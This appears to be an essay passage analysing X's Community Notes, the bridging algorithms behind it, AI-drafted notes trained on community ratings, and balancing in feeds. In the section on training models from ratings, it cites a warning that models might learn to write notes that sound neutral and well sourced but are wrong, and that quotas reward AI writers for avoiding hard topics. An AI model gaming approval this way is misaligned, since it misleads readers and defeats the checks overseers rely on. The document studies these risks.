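Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found the same weakness in notes about recent elections in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. As their title suggests, this follows from the rule itself, because a note that needs support from both sides will have the most trouble where the sides are furthest apart. Meta's *Community Notes* page describes a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Truong and colleagues report that the system published only about 6% of notes in its first months.

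A defender could reply that a correction only one side trusts may not persuade the people who need it. Republicans responded more warmly to the formula's choices, which gives this some support. But leaving out a note can also mislead readers. Andreou and Sirivianos cite experiments in which warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Readers used to seeing notes under scams may take the absence of a note under a false claim about immigration as a sign that the claim is accurate.

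### Which disagreements count?

Community Notes places every rater and note on a single dimension. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted its formula with two dimensions, using 213 million ratings. On a more recent set of ratings, the second dimension reduced prediction error by 6% for ratings not used to fit the model, while a third added almost nothing. They interpret the first dimension as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. The second interpretation is less certain because it rests mainly on which topics lie at the extremes of that dimension.

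They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X had displayed 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. So a note can remain hidden if it convinces Democrats and Republicans who trust health agencies but not those who don't.

If X added the second dimension to the software, it would still have to decide what to do about such notes. It could require agreement on both dimensions, which would hide more notes, or on either one, which would show more. Andreou and Sirivianos leave the choice open. The choice depends on which divisions a community most needs to bridge, which can't be determined from the ratings.

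Disagreement can also shrink because raters learn what is expected of them. In September 2022, the programme began to base permission to write notes on how often a person's ratings matched the final outcome. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings from before and after that October. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the middle. The researchers see this as evidence that people adjusted their ratings to keep their privileges.

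Elon Musk bought Twitter that same October, and the programme was growing, so the new rule may not explain the whole change. But people who were rating before October shifted more than newcomers did, which is some evidence for the researchers' view. They propose giving more weight to consistent raters, even those who consistently disagree with the majority. Otherwise, raters on one side may gradually learn to copy the other, and the system depends on independent opinions from both.

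Organised groups can exploit the need for agreement too. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated raters. When about 12% of the raters always marked down notes they considered helpful, the system stopped publishing helpful notes. That figure depends on the simulated raters and is not an estimate for X, but people do use the tactic. Columbia Journalism Review describes an account called Shadow of Ezra, which asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote down a note on one of its posts. The note lost its "helpful" status after about a day. We can't be sure the appeal was the cause, though the journal's researchers found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another.

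### Training a model on the community's ratings

AI could write notes much faster than volunteers. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), some of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose that both people and language models write notes while only people rate them. The ratings would also help train the models, a process they call "reinforcement learning from community feedback". It would work as follows:

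1. A reward model learns to predict how different types of rater would judge a draft note.
2. The software combines the predicted ratings to estimate the draft's note term, i_n.
3. Training pushes the language model to write notes with a higher estimated i_n.

Like the Habermas Machine, this method predicts each person's reaction separately, so that a large group doesn't outweigh a small one by size alone. In principle, the same method could make a chatbot fairer to the neighbour who receives an angry reply, because people on his side would help judge the chatbot's advice. But strangers don't rate private conversations, as they do public notes, so somebody would have to collect those judgements separately.

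X has put much of this into practice. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to connect AI systems that propose notes, and the number of notes displayed each day has risen by 86%. X's own system, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026 using only 22% of all ratings, according to Miller and colleagues, who belong to the team that built it. Of the posts with a displayed note, 30% had notes proposed only by humans and 42% only by AI, which suggests that AI is reaching posts volunteers would have missed.

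The Community Writer first predicts which posts are likely to end up with a displayed note. Two versions of Grok, X's language model, then research those posts and draft notes. One has had extra training on what raters found helpful. Other models throw out weak drafts. Once a note is submitted, another model checks its ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three or four people have rated it.

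Human raters still decide which notes appear, and the same formula applies to every note, but predictions of their ratings now determine much of what they get to rate. X also lets AI writers submit more notes if they have a higher success rate. A writer with a 10% success rate can submit 50 notes a day, while one with 20% can submit 500. Because X displays notes about scams four times as often as notes about immigration, an AI writer could raise its quota by avoiding immigration. The Community Writer covers a broad range of topics, but the quota gives AI writers an incentive to choose subjects that already have the best coverage.

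The success rates measure approval, not accuracy. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained to win high ratings might learn to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. They suggest having one AI attack a note and another defend it, so that raters can see its weak points. They also worry that models will settle on a bland style, that volunteers will lose interest, and that there will be too many notes to rate. The Community Writer's filters help with the last problem. Having independent fact-checkers examine a random sample of displayed AI notes, including notes on contested topics, would help address the risk of inaccurate notes.

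### Common ground or a fair share?

The idea behind Community Notes could apply well beyond fact-checks. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) use the title term for any system that increases understanding and trust across divides, whether it is a feed, an online consultation or a human facilitator. They argue that all of these direct people's limited attention and so reward some kinds of behaviour over others.

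To build bridging into a feed, a platform needs signals that a post is likely to help. Ovadya and Thorburn suggest three kinds: patterns of reaction, above all "diverse approval" (approval from people who normally disagree); surveys, for example about how warmly people feel towards the other side; and the content itself, such as whether a post is contemptuous. They doubt that simply showing people more posts from the other side would work, since this can make relations worse. Field tests of bridging rankings have so far found small improvements at best.

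Favouring posts that appeal to every group can unite a community, but it can also exclude people. On the neighbourhood forum, residents uphill and by the river might all enjoy posts about lost cats and the summer party. If the forum gave all ten places at the top of its page to posts that both groups liked, the riverside households' flood warnings might never reach anyone. Flooding is their most important concern, but posts about it would rank low because the uphill households didn't share that concern.

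In *Prosocial Media*, Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) therefore want platforms to pursue two aims together. "Bridging" finds what the members of a community have in common, and "balancing" gives each group within it a fair share of attention. The forum might reserve four of its ten places for posts that both groups like, then divide the other six between the groups. Labels would show which groups accept a post and which dispute it, so that readers don't mistake one group's opinion for everyone's.

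The two aims compete for the same places, and fairness has more than one meaning. Dividing six places by population would give the uphill households about four and the riverside households two, while treating the groups as equals would give them three each. If the street also divides into tenants and owners, somebody has to decide whether they need places too. Weyl and colleagues would let communities pay subscriptions to increase the weight of content they value, with subsidies for underserved groups. This would give platforms a source of income besides advertising, but without the subsidies, a wealthy group could buy the attention that balancing was supposed to share out.

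### Can agreement replace deliberation?

Li and colleagues describe Community Notes as a possible basis for AI that rests on "human deliberation, not just individual optimization". The system does go beyond individual optimization, since its formula rewards notes that people with different views can accept. However, calling the process deliberation goes too far. Raters may read the sources and think hard, but like the Polis participants they do so separately, without exchanging reasons or working out a compromise.

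Contributors seem to want a place to argue, since many write notes just to say that a post needs no note. Mohammadi and colleagues counted about 105,000 English notes in the category made up largely of such objections. They also cite an experiment in which pairs wrote more helpful notes than individuals did, and politically mixed pairs did better on posts that leaned Republican.

X has tried to bring some of this exchange into the system. In its "collaborative notes", an AI writes a draft and contributors suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examined all 19,146 of these notes and found that feedback made them more helpful. The most useful suggestions challenged the draft's main claim, a kind of objection that a rating alone can't express. Yet X displayed these notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone, partly because too few people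 took part. Most were about posts with no other notes, so the cases may also have been harder.

Agreement can also be shallow or wrong. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that puppy videos would do well under diverse approval without improving political debate. People on the left and right may also share a prejudice against a small minority, and a bridging system could reward posts that express it. Both sides of the forum might enjoy posts that mock people on the next street, who have no vote. Even reducing hostility can have mixed results. Ovadya and Thorburn cite an intervention that made people less hostile to the other party but more supportive of political violence.

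They answer that diverse approval is a promising signal but not a complete solution. They would use several measures, add limits where agreement could hurt people, and keep checking whether understanding and trust had really improved. They also stress that bridging doesn't require people to hold the same opinions, since someone can value an opponent's post and still disagree with it. And they ask critics to compare bridging's risks with those of existing feeds, which often reward division and get much less scrutiny. This is a strong argument for trying bridging where a platform would otherwise rank by comments, but a weaker one for letting it settle disputes that the community has not discussed.

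Goodhart's law also applies to software that imitates people's judgement. People posting on the forum could learn which phrases its imitation panel likes and add them to any post. Community Notes is partly protected because real people rate each note before X displays it. Li and colleagues would strengthen this protection by verifying that each rater is a real, separate person and by limiting coordinated accounts. A feed that ranks millions of posts can't have people rate each one first, so it would depend more on regular checks by new panels.

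Deliberation and automated ranking could therefore do different jobs. Ratings can quickly show which notices people at both ends of the street find useful, so residents don't need a weekend meeting for that. They could instead meet to decide which groups should count as sides, how many places each should have, and whether a flood warning should appear even if most of the street would rather not see it. The forum's software could then apply their decisions until the next meeting.
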